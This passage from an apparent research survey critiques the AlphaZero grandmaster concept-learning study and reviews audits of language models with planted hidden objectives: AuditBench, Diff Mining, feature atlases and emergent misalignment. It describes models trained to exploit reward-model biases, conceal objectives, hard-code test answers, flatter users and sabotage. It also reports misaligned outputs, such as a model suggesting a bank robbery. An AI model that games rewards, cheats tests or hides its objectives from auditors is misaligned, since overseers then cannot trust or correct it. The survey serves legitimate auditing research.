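Each puzzle was a position from a concept's set of prototypes, and its solution was the move AlphaZero preferred. In phase 1, each player tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. In phase 2, the player saw the same puzzles again, now with the lines of play that AlphaZero had calculated. In phase 3, the player tried new puzzles for the same concepts.

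Schut and colleagues never named or described the concepts to the players, or told them which concept a puzzle illustrated. They wanted to avoid the ways a written explanation can go wrong. Chess coaches also teach with sets of puzzles on one theme, but they can usually tell their students the theme. These players had to work it out from four solved examples.

| Grandmaster | Solved in phase 1 | Solved in phase 3 |
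|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The bottom row is the sum of the others. Schut and colleagues report a gain of 6 percentage points for the fourth player, which would fit 7 of 16 (44%), so one of the figures for that player is probably an error.

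### What so few puzzles can show

All four players improved. If they had learned nothing and each was as likely to do better as worse, all four would still improve one time in 16. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. By chance alone, at least eight of the ten changes would be increases about one time in 18.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, and they call the gain statistically significant. (The standard error estimates how much the average might vary by chance.) The average is correct, since 11 extra puzzles over 13 concepts comes to 0.85, but the standard error is too small. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. When changes like these add up to 11, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is then at most about 2.7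 standard errors above zero, compared with seven using the reported figures. It may still be significant, but the evidence is much weaker than the article suggests.

Nearly half of the gain also comes from one player, who solved no puzzles in phase 1 and so could not do worse in phase 3. The other three solved 13 of 40 puzzles in phase 1 and 19 of 39 in phase 3, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

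Puzzle difficulty is another source of luck. Schut and colleagues assigned puzzles to phases 1 and 3 at random, but with four puzzles per concept, one phase could easily get the harder ones. Each player studied different concepts, because the researchers wanted to try as many as possible in the little time the players had. If two players had studied the same concept, one could have taken the two sets in reverse order to cancel out any difference in difficulty. Without that overlap, the results don't show whether the first player learned quickly or had easier concepts. The lack of gain on five concepts could likewise be due to the concept, the player or a hard set of phase 3 puzzles.

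Schut and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They call their work a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would need a larger study.

### What a control group would have separated

A larger study of the same design would still not show what the players had learned. Schut and colleagues concede that phase 2 may have primed them to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves in general, but reply that top players look for such moves anyway. That is a fair point, but phase 2 also showed the players that AlphaZero's move differed from their own choice in three-quarters of these puzzles, which experience could not have taught them. A player who became more suspicious of the natural move might have scored better in phase 3 without learning any of the concepts.

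A control group could have separated these explanations. Its members would study solved AlphaZero puzzles unrelated to the concept, then take the same phase 3 test. Practice, familiarity with AlphaZero's style and the expectation of strange moves would help both groups, so any further advantage for the players taught the concept would be due to the concept. With so few grandmasters available, each could serve as their own control by taking tests on six concepts but studying only three of them.

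Studying a concept's prototypes quite likely improved the human players' chess in general, since AI students trained on such prototypes also played better on random positions.

The comparison would need many more puzzles, though, because the grandmasters gave only 51 answers in phase 3. Suppose that half of their gain was general, so that a control group would have reached 36% while the taught group reached 47%. A study would need about 300 answers from each group, even if all the answers were independent, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% threshold.

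Another limitation is that only AlphaZero's move counted as correct. When two moves were about equally good, a player could gain points by learning which kind AlphaZero tends to play, or lose points by choosing the other move. Ratings of every chosen move by a second strong engine would have made it clearer whether the players' moves had become better or only more like AlphaZero's.

### A bishop move that prepares a queen sacrifice

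Schut and colleagues describe two puzzles from a concept on which one grandmaster went from none of four to two of four. In the first, White is about to make the ninth move of the game. Chess notation gives the piece and the square it moves to, with columns lettered a to h from White's left and rows numbered 1 to 8 from White's side. The grandmaster chose 9.Be3, bishop to e3, which brings a piece into play near the centre, as any textbook recommends. AlphaZero played 9.Bg5, which puts the bishop two rows further forward. It expected the game to continue like this:

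| Move | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Bishop to g5 | Pawn to h6, attacking the bishop |
| 10 | Bishop back to e3 | Castles, moving the king towards the corner behind its pawns |
| 11 | Knight takes a knight on d4 | Pawn takes White's knight |
| 12 | Queen takes that pawn | Knight to g4, opening a line from Black's bishop to White's queen |
| 13 | Pawn takes the knight and leaves the queen to its fate | Bishop takes the queen |
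| 14 | Bishop takes that bishop | |

After White's tenth move, the bishop is on e3 and it is Black's turn, as it would have been after 9.Be3, the move the grandmaster wanted. The only difference is that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

The sacrifice on move 13 depends on that pawn. Players conventionally value a queen at nine points and a bishop or knight at three, so White gives up nine points for six, plus the pawn won on move 12. Such a trade usually loses. Here, according to Schut and colleagues, White has the better position because Black's pawn has moved to h6, which leaves the king vulnerable. With the pawn still on h7, White's position would be lost. The sacrifice is even more unusual because White gets no quick checkmate and continues to bring out pieces.

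Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both familiar ideas, but Schut and colleagues consider it potentially new to use the first to prepare the second for a long-term advantage.

A player could also choose 9.Bg5 without seeing the queen sacrifice. "Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero" points out that after 9.Be3, Black can exchange a pair of knights, move the other knight to the edge of the board and advance a pawn to f5 with a good position. That advance is weaker with a pawn on h6. A player needed only AlphaZero's first move to solve the puzzle, so the score doesn't show whether they planned the queen sacrifice or just wanted to hinder the f-pawn.

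In the second puzzle, White makes a quiet queen move, 21.Qd2. Five moves later in AlphaZero's line, White advances one of the pawns in front of its king to b4, where Black's queen takes it with check. White gains space and opens the position at a bad moment for Black. The grandmaster thought the queen move was useful but called the plan to advance the b-pawn "not natural".

In both puzzles, White makes a modest move that prepares an unconventional sacrifice. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for long-term or preventive goals, often by placing one's own pieces better. This description is so broad that it would fit much of strong chess.

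The gain from zero to two of four puzzles is also weak evidence that the player learned this concept. If the grandmasters had learned nothing and had a constant one-in-four chance of solving any puzzle, they would score zero on a concept in phase 1 and at least two in phase 3 about 8% of the time. Among 13 concepts, that would happen about once.

### Relating the concepts to known ones

The concepts had no names, so Schut and colleagues explored their meaning through a graph that links them to labelled concepts, some from the Stockfish engine and some from a collection of strategic themes. Each link has a direction and a positive or negative weight.

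The concept behind the two puzzles has a positive link to White's space, which the researchers say fits the plans in the puzzles. The link from space to the concept is negative, which they attribute to space being easier to gain when a player has little of it. The concept and recapture have positive links in both directions, perhaps because White wins material back later in the line.

These interpretations are sensible, but Schut and colleagues made them after seeing the graph, and their explanation in terms of space fits both a positive and a negative link. They could have tested that explanation by using another concept's puzzles to predict its links before looking at its part of the graph.

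A graph of this kind can also relate a concept only to those on the human list, so it will not show any part of AlphaZero's concept that has no counterpart there. This is a serious limitation in a search for new categories, because a concept that only combined space with recapture might have the same links as one that also contained something else.

### New concepts, or familiar ones with different priorities

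Schut and colleagues distinguish three possible sources of superhuman play: computing power, new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge that people do not have. They set computing power aside and call the other two "superhuman knowledge". By this definition, an unexpected use of a familiar idea counts as superhuman knowledge, even if it involves no new category.

The researchers' explanation of the results mostly concerns unexpected uses of ideas. They suggest that people learn which ideas usually matter in which positions and stop considering the others. AlphaZero never learned those habits from people. It places less emphasis on material and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. A human player who sees the queen under attack on move 12 will probably look for a safe square and may never examine the line where White gives it up. The researchers also note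 that AlphaZero learned to play the best move, while people play to beat particular opponents, who get tired and run short of time.

"Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero" argues that computing power cannot be set aside so easily, because players often know a concept and spot it in a position but miss something critical in the calculations and so don't play the move. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) gives this some support, finding that engines' recommended lines often exceed the cognitive limits of most players. That finding applies mainly to players weaker than these four grandmasters. However, one of the four called an AlphaZero idea "hard to spot" even after seeing the solution, which is how players talk about an idea they would recognise.

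Errors in calculation explain the failures in phase 1 better than the gains in phase 3, because studying a dozen solved puzzles would hardly improve a grandmaster's calculation. If the gains are real, the players probably learned which moves deserve a closer look. Much chess knowledge is of this kind, so learning a concept and directing one's calculation better may be partly the same thing. Researchers could test directly whether players lacked the concept by showing them the position after move 14 twice, once with the black pawn on h6 and once with it on h7, and asking which side is better. Players who judged both correctly would already understand the idea and would only have failed to find the moves leading to the position.

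The stronger claim has some support, since some of the grandmasters' comments described the moves as new, and there are few better judges. A concept can also be new even if its parts are familiar. A fork is just one piece attacking two others at once, but it is a category of its own because players recognise it in new positions and plan around it. Researchers could test whether AlphaZero's concepts are like this by giving players a few solved examples of one concept and asking them to pick out more from a mixed set of positions. Schut and colleagues tested only whether players found the right move. The present evidence better supports the different-priorities reading, and these concepts count only as unexpected answers until someone shows that experts can sort positions by them.

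### Later studies with players

No replication or larger version of the grandmaster study appears to have followed. Later experiments with chess players have asked other questions.

Press and Golubev's method puts machine-found motifs into words. They asked 15 titled masters to choose the more convincing of two explanations, one from this method and one that the same language model gave when asked directly. The masters preferred the method's explanation in 60% of 232 choices, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.5% to 70.9%, so the preference could be due to chance. When two masters judged the same pair, they agreed only 63% of the time. Nobody tested whether the masters played better afterwards.

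*Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) describes an experiment with 20 players from local chess clubs that tests whether an engine's advice helps more when it allows for the moves a human is likely to play next than when it assumes perfect play. AlphaZero's lines raise the same problem, since a queen sacrifice is useful only to someone who can handle the position that follows. But the players were given help with moves and did not study a concept and then look for it in new positions.

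There is better evidence that people learn from superhuman programs without anyone extracting concepts. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of anecdotes about AI, cites 2023 research which found that human Go players improved after superhuman programs appeared, by breaking away from traditional strategies. In chess, Press and Golubev mention a pattern that masters noticed in AlphaZero's games and could describe in a sentence: it often pushes the pawn at the edge of the board to h6 to restrict a castled king. Concept vectors are worth the trouble only if players learn more from a concept's prototypes than from spending the same time on AlphaZero's games in general. The study lacked the control group needed to make this comparison.

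Other researchers could now make that comparison, because Schut and colleagues published the puzzles from the study. They withheld the players' individual answers for privacy and cannot share AlphaZero's code.

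## Audits of language models with planted objectives

Researchers can plant an objective in a language model and test whether auditors discover it. They train the model to have a particular goal or habit, train it to hide this, and give it to auditors who know only that something is there. Anyone who knows the planted objective can then check whether the auditors found it. This check was not possible for AlphaZero's concepts, because nobody knew beforehand what the network had learned.

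### The blind auditing game

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic ran a test of this kind with four teams of people and one model. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues later rebuilt that model from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which anyone can download, and described the training in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025).

The planted objective concerns reward models. To make a chatbot give answers that people like, developers can train a second network, called a reward model, to score answers as people would. They then adjust the chatbot until its answers score well. Reward models make mistakes, and a chatbot can learn to exploit those mistakes. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) used a language model to propose and refine candidate biases, and found that a leading reward model often favours answers with redundant spacing. The experimenters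 at Anthropic invented 52 similarly odd biases, including supposed preferences for recipes that contain chocolate, numbers with at least one decimal place, and answers that give a country's population in brackets after its name.

The experimenters first trained the model on documents that present these biases as fact, then trained it to exploit the biases in its answers and conceal this. They left five biases out of the second stage, and Sheshadri and colleagues did the same with their copy. The copy also learned to exploit those five, which it had only read about. So the training seems to have produced one general aim, to do whatever reward models are thought to score highly, rather than just a collection of habits.

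*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) mentions that the work took tens of researcher-hours.

The auditors' success counters a common worry about interpretability, that researchers see in a feature whatever they already expect. But the researchers who ran the game had trained the SAE on this model's own activations and on the documents about the biases. This gave the SAE an advantage, because the planted concept recurred throughout its training data.

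The SAE used in the replication lacked that advantage, because another company had trained it on the original Llama model and ordinary chat. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the rebuilt model on its training prompts, added up each feature's activation at the token that introduces the model's reply, and examined the 20 features with the highest totals. One of these features was active where the model put a population in brackets, added a needless decimal place, recommended a film or urged the user to vote. It was also active on the documents that describe the biases.

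An auditor would want to find a single feature behind such different habits. But in the original Llama, this feature is mostly active on technical and scientific text, including chemistry terms, so an automatic label based on that model would be unlikely to suggest an objective. The researchers could recognise the feature's role because they already knew the biases. They say they are unsure whether it would have helped an auditing team.

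### Agents that play the game

A human team can play the auditing game only once, because its members can't forget the answer, but a language model can start afresh each time. In July 2025, Anthropic reported on an auditing agent, a language model that calls tools in a loop and reads the results before its next step. The agent could chat with the model from the game, analyse its training data and use interpretability tools. Under realistic conditions, it found the planted objective in 13% of runs.

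The agent often fixated on an early hypothesis, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Extra attempts alone could account for the gain if the pooling step can pick out the right answer. Four independent runs with a 13% success rate each would include at least one success about 43% of the time.

Anthropic describes interpretability tools as "key" to winning, along with semantic search, which finds passages in the training data by their meaning. In one example, the agent used interpretability to hypothesize that the model recommended bottled water too often, and then confirmed it. Unsupervised search ought to help in this way, with a feature suggesting the hypothesis and a separate check testing it.

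Semantic search can lead an auditor to training documents that state the biases in plain words. This is a sensible way to audit a model, but it is not evidence that activations reveal unforeseen concepts.

Anthropic also developed the agent on the same game that it used as the test, and warns that this may make the results unrepresentative.

### AuditBench

A single planted objective can't show which tools work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others appear only in certain contexts, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

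The researchers planted each of the 14 behaviours in two ways. They trained one set of models on 6,000 conversations, half showing the behaviour and half ordinary. They trained the other set on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which a model called PRISM-4, the name given to all the trained models, had shown the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method, which made 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

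In a summary of the work, Sheshadri and colleagues report that, before training against confession, the models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts and those trained on conversations on about 9%. The stronger method of training against confession reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%.

The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and instructed to identify the planted behaviour. After a fixed amount of work, it had to make ten guesses. A run counted as a success if another language model judged that any of the ten matched the planted behaviour. The agent could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had an extra tool. It audited each model 16 times in each configuration, for a total of 11,648 audits.

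| What the agent had besides plain chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| One of three tools in which a second model writes many varied prompts | 51.6%, 53.2% or 58.0% |
| The same prompting techniques without the second model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Conversations collected by another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools prompt the model many times in unusual ways and give the agent all the results, without examining the network's internals. The same techniques hardly helped when the agent had to write its own prompts.

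Five tools used activations, and their value depended on how the researchers had trained the models. When models had received the milder training against confession, these tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for models trained on documents, but barely changed it for models trained on conversations. With the stronger training, the agent did worse with these tools than with plain chat, by 3.5 percentage points on document-trained models and 3.8 on conversation-trained ones. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model.

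### How the SAE tool chose what to show

AuditBench tested one particular SAE tool, and its designers made choices that limited what an agent could discover with it.

The tool used 50 fixed, general investigative prompts. The researchers ran each model on these prompts, recorded its activations at layer 50, and kept the 50 most active features at every token, using features and labels from an existing SAE. Claude Haiku 4.5 then removed features about syntax and other low-level matters, and scored how well the features at each token fit a common theme. The tool left out tokens that scored below 0.4, because the researchers thought incoherent sets of features were probably noise.

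The agent could ask for this list but could not choose the prompts. If it suspected that a model behaved strangely when discussing a particular law, it could ask the model about that law but could not see which features were active in the reply.

Ranking features by how active they are also brings up features that are normally strong in Llama, and it doesn't favour those that became stronger when the researchers planted the behaviour. The SAE came from the original Llama, so it had no features for anything a model learned later, unless the later training reused an existing feature.

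The theme filter is the most awkward choice for finding new categories. It reduces noise by favouring sets of features that a language model can recognise as belonging together. A new category could easily look incoherent, because its features would have familiar labels with no obvious connection.

The SAE tool did help in one case. Some of the models express scepticism about regulating AI when a conversation turns to specific legislation. On the version that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession, the agent found this behaviour in one of 16 runs with plain chat and in eight of 16 with the SAE tool. The tool's list included features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy until the bias showed.

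A difference that large would arise by chance less than one time in 100, though the researchers chose the case as an example from among many. They had also developed their tools and set the 0.4 threshold using 12 models that included this one. Other tools did better on the same model. The agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with two of the prompting tools, and in 14 with an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words.

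It would help to see the list that the original Llama produces on the same prompts, because questions that investigate an AI system might well activate AI governance features in any version of the model. If so, the agent was lucky that a common feature pointed towards the right behaviour.

### Recognising an answer and finding one

Sheshadri and colleagues also evaluated the tools without the investigating agent. In one check, they told a language model what the planted behaviour was and asked whether a tool's output was strong evidence for it. Tools that did well in these checks often failed to help the agent, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

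One planted behaviour was cheating on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the test cases and presenting the result as a complete solution. On a model with this behaviour, the SAE tool returned a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. Someone who already knows about the cheating can see that this feature is relevant, but the agents responded by asking general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating.

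In two-thirds of the runs where one of the simpler prompting tools was available, the agents never called it. With another tool, which steered models towards honesty, the models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agents spent their time investigating these.

A feature may look like a discovery to someone who knows the answer and like one more item on a long list to everyone else. This is a problem for any claim of unsupervised discovery that rests on matching features to a known answer. The feature in the rebuilt auditing-game model has passed only the easier test of being recognised by people who knew the biases.

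Stronger agents might make better use of the same list, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow. The difference from Anthropic's July 2025 result may also come from the SAEs, because the SAE in the blind game was trained on the documents about the planted biases and the SAE in AuditBench was not. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found in *Would This Change Your Answer?* that tools for reading activations gave agents no advantage on behaviours that nobody had planted.

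### Comparing a model with its earlier version

An auditor who has the model from before the suspect training can look directly for what changed. Diff Mining, the method that Kocher and colleagues propose, does this without using activations from inside the network. It compares the scores that the two versions give to every possible next token, called logits. For a token $v$ after a passage $x$, the change is

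$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\mathrm{FT}}(x) - \ell^v_{\mathrm{B}}(x)$$

where $\ell^v_{\mathrm{FT}}$ is the logit in the further-trained model and $\ell^v_{\mathrm{B}}$ the logit in the original, or base, model. The method runs both versions on ordinary web text that has nothing to do with the planted behaviour. At each position it lists the $K$ tokens whose logits rose most. It then counts how often each token appears on these lists:

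$$s(v) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\!\left[v \in \mathcal{S}^{(n,t)}\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{S}^{(n,t)}$ is the list for position $t$ of passage $n$. The auditor receives the $K$ tokens with the highest counts. Kocher and colleagues recommend using 1,000 passages, the first 30 positions of each, and lists of 100 tokens.

The method can detect changes that would almost never appear in the model's answers. Suppose the original model, partway through a passage about the weather, gives "chocolate" a one-in-a-million chance of coming next. Adding 3 to its logit multiplies the odds by about 20, so the chance rises to about 20 in a million. A person chatting with the model would not notice. But if most other logits have moved less, "chocolate" will be near the top of the list, and if this happens in thousands of passages, it will have a high count.

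Kocher and colleagues applied Diff Mining to the rebuilt auditing-game model and found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 planted biases. The four highest-ranked tokens were versions of "AI". "Kotlin", a programming language, ranked fifth and "chocolate" eighth, while "decimal", "population" and the names of several chemical elements ranked lower. The planted biases include one about chocolate in recipes, one about decimal places, and one about giving any element's atomic number in brackets.

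The search was unsupervised in the sense that no human labels went into the list. But the researchers already knew the biases when they matched tokens to them, and a token indicates only the subject of a bias, not the behaviour. "Kotlin" corresponds to a supposed dislike of a feature of the language called nullable types. "Math" corresponds to a supposed preference for reassuring users that maths can be difficult, which an auditor would have little reason to guess from seeing "math" on a list.

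Some matches could also be luck, because a common word has many chances to fit one of 52 biases on many subjects. Matching the same tokens against a different invented list of 52 biases would show how many fit by accident. But luck is a poor explanation for the cluster of aluminium, iron, silicon, calcium, sodium and copper, and the overall pattern is probably real.

The choice of text also affects what the method finds. With Spanish or multilingual passages, it produced words for colours, which fit a bias about colour words in Spanish answers. With school maths problems, it found a bias about writing probabilities as odds. An auditor without the answer key could try several languages and subjects, but would then have more tokens to sort through.

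Kocher and colleagues tested whether the list helps an auditor on other models, each trained on a single subject, such as false facts about baking cakes. An agent built on GPT-5 identified the subject better with the list than it did without the list or with an earlier method that compares activations. This is good evidence that Diff Mining can suggest the subject of such training. Kocher and colleagues expect the tokens to give auditors a head start on the auditing-game model, which has 52 biases and was trained to conceal them.

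### Subtracting what other models share

The original version of a suspect model may not be available. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, 2026) compares the suspect model with a panel of other models instead.

They begin by training one sparse dictionary on four models together. Its encoder takes the activations of all four on the same text and produces a single set of features, $z_A$. Each model has its own decoder, which rebuilds that model's activations from the shared features. To audit a fifth model, they leave the features unchanged and fit only a new decoder, $D_\star$, on neutral text. They then subtract the reconstruction from the fifth model's actual activations $h_\star$:

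$$r_\star(x) = h_\star(x) - D_\star z_A(x)$$

If an activation is $(2, 1, 3)$ and the best reconstruction from the panel's features is $(2, 1, 0)$, the residual $r_\star$ is $(0, 0, 3)$. Wu and Che train a second SAE on these residuals. Its features represent what the panel's features could not reconstruct, so common patterns such as grammar or politeness should take up less of the dictionary.

The researchers planted each of three objectives in two models, Mistral and Qwen: promoting a fictional dessert brand, arguing for Ptolemy's ancient model of the planets, and inserting praise of the Flying Spaghetti Monster, the deity of a parody religion. They repeated the procedure three times for each model and report six paired runs in total. In all six, a feature for the planted objective ranked first in the residual dictionary. On Mistral they also trained an ordinary SAE and a crosscoder, which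 is a shared dictionary for two models. The highest-ranked relevant feature was 12th on average in the SAE and 9th in the crosscoder.

The ranking depended on knowing the objective. Wu and Che sorted the features by how much more active they were on answers that showed the planted objective than on control answers. An auditor would need to know which prompts bring the objective out to assemble these two groups. Comparing the groups did most of the narrowing, and without that comparison an auditor would have to search the whole dictionary. Residual dictionaries that the researchers trained on general text, using models with nothing planted, had 2,939 active features for Mistral and 6,723 for Qwen.

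The comparison with the ordinary SAE may also be uneven. For the dessert brand in Mistral, the residual dictionary was trained on about 17,000 token positions, 59% of them from answers to prompts that bring out the objective. The ordinary SAE had the same number of features but was trained on 400 million tokens, most of which must have been on other subjects, so it was much less likely to learn a feature for a dessert. Training an ordinary SAE on the same few hundred answers would show whether the advantage comes from subtracting the panel's features. The ordinary SAE's rank of 12th out of 4,096 is also good enough that an auditor who had the contrast and read the top 20 features would probably find the objective with either method.

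Wu and Che also tested whether the features affect behaviour. When they suppressed the six highest-ranked directions while the model was writing, the share of answers with the planted objective fell from 100% to zero. This is evidence that the features help produce the behaviour, although the researchers note that strong suppression can also make answers generic. The control answers never contained the objective, before or after suppression, which shows only that suppression did not introduce it.

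Wu and Che also report a result that nobody planted. Comparing 96 political transcripts with 96 neutral ones, they found a group of residual features in Qwen for emergency powers, the suspension of media during unrest, and arguments that put public order above individual rights. Suppressing these features reduced the share of answers on social issues that emphasised law and order from 100% to 42%. The group is unusual only relative to the panel of four models from Western developers, and Wu and Che say it might no longer stand out against a panel with more closely related models. They had chosen politics as the subject before they searched, so only the particular framing was unexpected.

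### Why planted training may be easy to detect

Both methods benefit from the way experimenters plant objectives. If all the documents in a round of training concern cakes, the model can improve its predictions by raising the scores of words about cakes everywhere, even in text about the weather, because no document penalises it for predicting those words in other contexts. An auditor can then discover the subject without seeing the planted behaviour.

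According to Kocher and colleagues, Julian Minder and other researchers argue that models with such narrow training are unrealistically easy to detect and make poor tests of auditing. Minder's group had developed the earlier activation-comparison method and found that it worked less well when they mixed unrelated text into the training data. Diff Mining still outperformed that method when the data contained two parts unrelated text to one part text about the planted subject, so Diff Mining does not depend entirely on pure training data.

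In another experiment, Kocher and colleagues sorted the changed tokens into topics using non-negative matrix factorisation, which McGrath and colleagues had tried on AlphaZero. The model had learned false facts about baking and about comments in computer code. One topic was mostly baking and another mostly code. A further topic consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from the headings of the training documents, so it reflected the documents' formatting rather than either subject.

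AuditBench contains a similar clue. Its models that give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers learned to do so from conversations with such researchers. One of the prompting tools led the models to write messages in the role of a user, and the invented users often claimed to work at Anthropic because the training had such a conspicuous subject. With this tool, the agent found the behaviour in 14 of 16 runs on a conversation-trained model.

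A goal that develops during ordinary training might have no training documents about it and no distinctive users. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that behaviours which emerge more diffusely may be harder to audit than the ones they planted. A more realistic test would use side effects of training, such as emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave much more widely.

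Planted objectives are still useful because researchers know what an audit should find. If a tool cannot help an agent find an objective that left obvious traces, there is little reason to expect it to do better when the traces are faint. The weak result for SAEs in AuditBench is therefore stronger evidence than the success of Diff Mining or the feature atlas, although it applies to only one way of using SAEs and one rather small auditor model.

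### What the auditors could discover

The teams in the blind game did not know the planted objective, so the winning teams identified a concept they had not anticipated, and they did so without labelled examples of it. Their answer matched the planted objective, so they had not just read their own theory into the features. Few other cases of unsupervised search allow such a clear check.

But people in the auditors' own field had devised the objective, so the auditors could draw on their knowledge of that field. Exploiting reward models is a familiar worry in AI safety. AuditBench includes other familiar worries, such as flattery, cheating on tests and secret loyalties. An agent with ten guesses might name some of them without looking at the model. Running the agent without access to the model would show how much of the 35.5% comes from knowing what experimenters tend to plant.

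The auditors also knew there was something to find. In practice, they would often examine models with no hidden objective, and a tool that always suggests one would be of little use. AuditBench does not measure false alarms on such models, because each of its 56 models has a planted behaviour. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two benign models. A human auditor working with an agent flagged neither of them and found all three saboteurs, but none of the saboteurs had been trained to conceal its behaviour.

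AuditBench does not reward the discovery of new categories. A guess succeeds only when it matches a description that the experimenters wrote in advance, and all 14 descriptions use ordinary words. An agent would get no credit for finding a real oddity of Llama that nobody had planted, or a grouping that has no name.

Experimenters could design an auditing game for the harder task of discovering an unfamiliar concept. They would train a model to treat two groups of inputs differently, where no familiar concept separates the groups. Auditors could then show that they had found the category by sorting new inputs correctly, as chess players could show that they had learned a new concept by sorting positions.

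## Behaviours that nobody planted

Language models also develop habits that nobody intended, and researchers have no known answer to check their explanations against. To test a proposed cause, they have to change something in the network or its input and see whether the habit changes too.

### Bad advice and a cartoon villain

In 2025, Jan Betley and other researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, including some in favour of enslaving humans. This effect, called emergent misalignment, was a surprise because a description of the training data, such as "insecure code", doesn't suggest that the model will become hostile in general.

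Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect after training GPT-4o on bad advice in eight other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, a version trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Versions trained on correct advice did not become misaligned. The effect also appeared when the researchers rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers. Because a reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written answer, they suspected that the model already represented broad misbehaviour and that training only brought it out.

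To find that representation, they trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on activations from GPT-4o. They then ran the model before and after the bad-advice training on 44 questions likely to bring out misbehaviour, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. For each feature $i$ they computed

$$\Delta_i = \bar f_i^{\,\text{after}} - \bar f_i^{\,\text{before}}$$

where $\bar f_i$ is the feature's average value on those questions. They averaged this change over nine misaligned versions of the model and sorted the features by it. Next they steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features and had another model grade the answers.

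| Step | Features left | What the researchers supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Train the SAE | 2.1 million | The model, the layer and the text, but no labels |
| Rank by increase | 1,000 | Questions chosen because they bring out the misbehaviour |
| Steer and grade | 10 | A definition of the misbehaviour and a grader for it |
| Describe | 10 | Labels, written by people and a language model |

The feature with the strongest effect had ranked tenth by increase in activation. In ordinary text it is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, and in chat logs on prompts that tell a model to play a persona without rules. Steering with it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and steering against it reduced the misbehaviour of the badly trained versions. The researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature and found that its change in activation separated every misaligned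 model they examined from every aligned one.

Wang and colleagues explain emergent misalignment by the many kinds of character a model learns to imitate when it learns to predict human writing. A model trained on bad advice about cars can fit that data by making a villain character more active, because a villain would give such advice. A villain would also rob banks, so the model becomes more likely to imitate that behaviour too.

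Six of the other nine features relate to sarcasm or satire, some of them loosely. This result is arguably less predictable, since an auditor who expected malice might not have thought of jokes, even though text full of terrible advice is often meant as a joke. Compared with the models trained on subtly wrong advice, those trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd answers, and a feature for sarcasm in fiction was more active in them.

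### How much the search found by itself

The SAE's training was the only step that made no reference to misbehaviour, so Wang and colleagues repeated the ranking without the 44 questions, using only the data from the bad-advice training. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. The comparison can therefore rank the relevant features highly before anyone has seen the model misbehave more generally, but somebody would then have to read 100 labels and recognise which mattered. The researchers say they do not know how the steering step would work without a known behaviour to grade.

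Researchers could also have reached the same hypothesis more easily, by reading what the study's reasoning models wrote before answering. After being rewarded for wrong answers, some of these models wrote that they were playing a "bad boy" persona. This text supports the persona explanation without relying on the SAE.

The SAE had a clearer advantage with mixed data. When Wang and colleagues varied the share of bad answers in the training data, misbehaviour appeared at between 25% and 75%, depending on the subject. The toxic persona feature was already substantially more active at 5%, when the misalignment score was still zero. They suggest using such features as an early warning. But they already knew which feature to watch. Each mixture also produced a separate model, so the one trained on 5% bad answers might never misbehave, and the warning would then be false.

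The researchers acknowledge that this was an easy case. Others had already identified the behaviour, a model could grade it reliably, and the training was short and narrow enough that a misaligned representation was likely to be one of its largest effects. The toxic persona was an unexpected explanation, since few people would have looked for fictional villains behind bad car advice, but villains are already a familiar category.

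### Does the feature that changed most cause the behaviour?

A feature can change a great deal during training without affecting the answers. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, therefore estimated how much each feature contributed to a particular answer:

$$\delta_i = -(g \cdot d_i)\,\big((a - \bar a) \cdot d_i\big)$$

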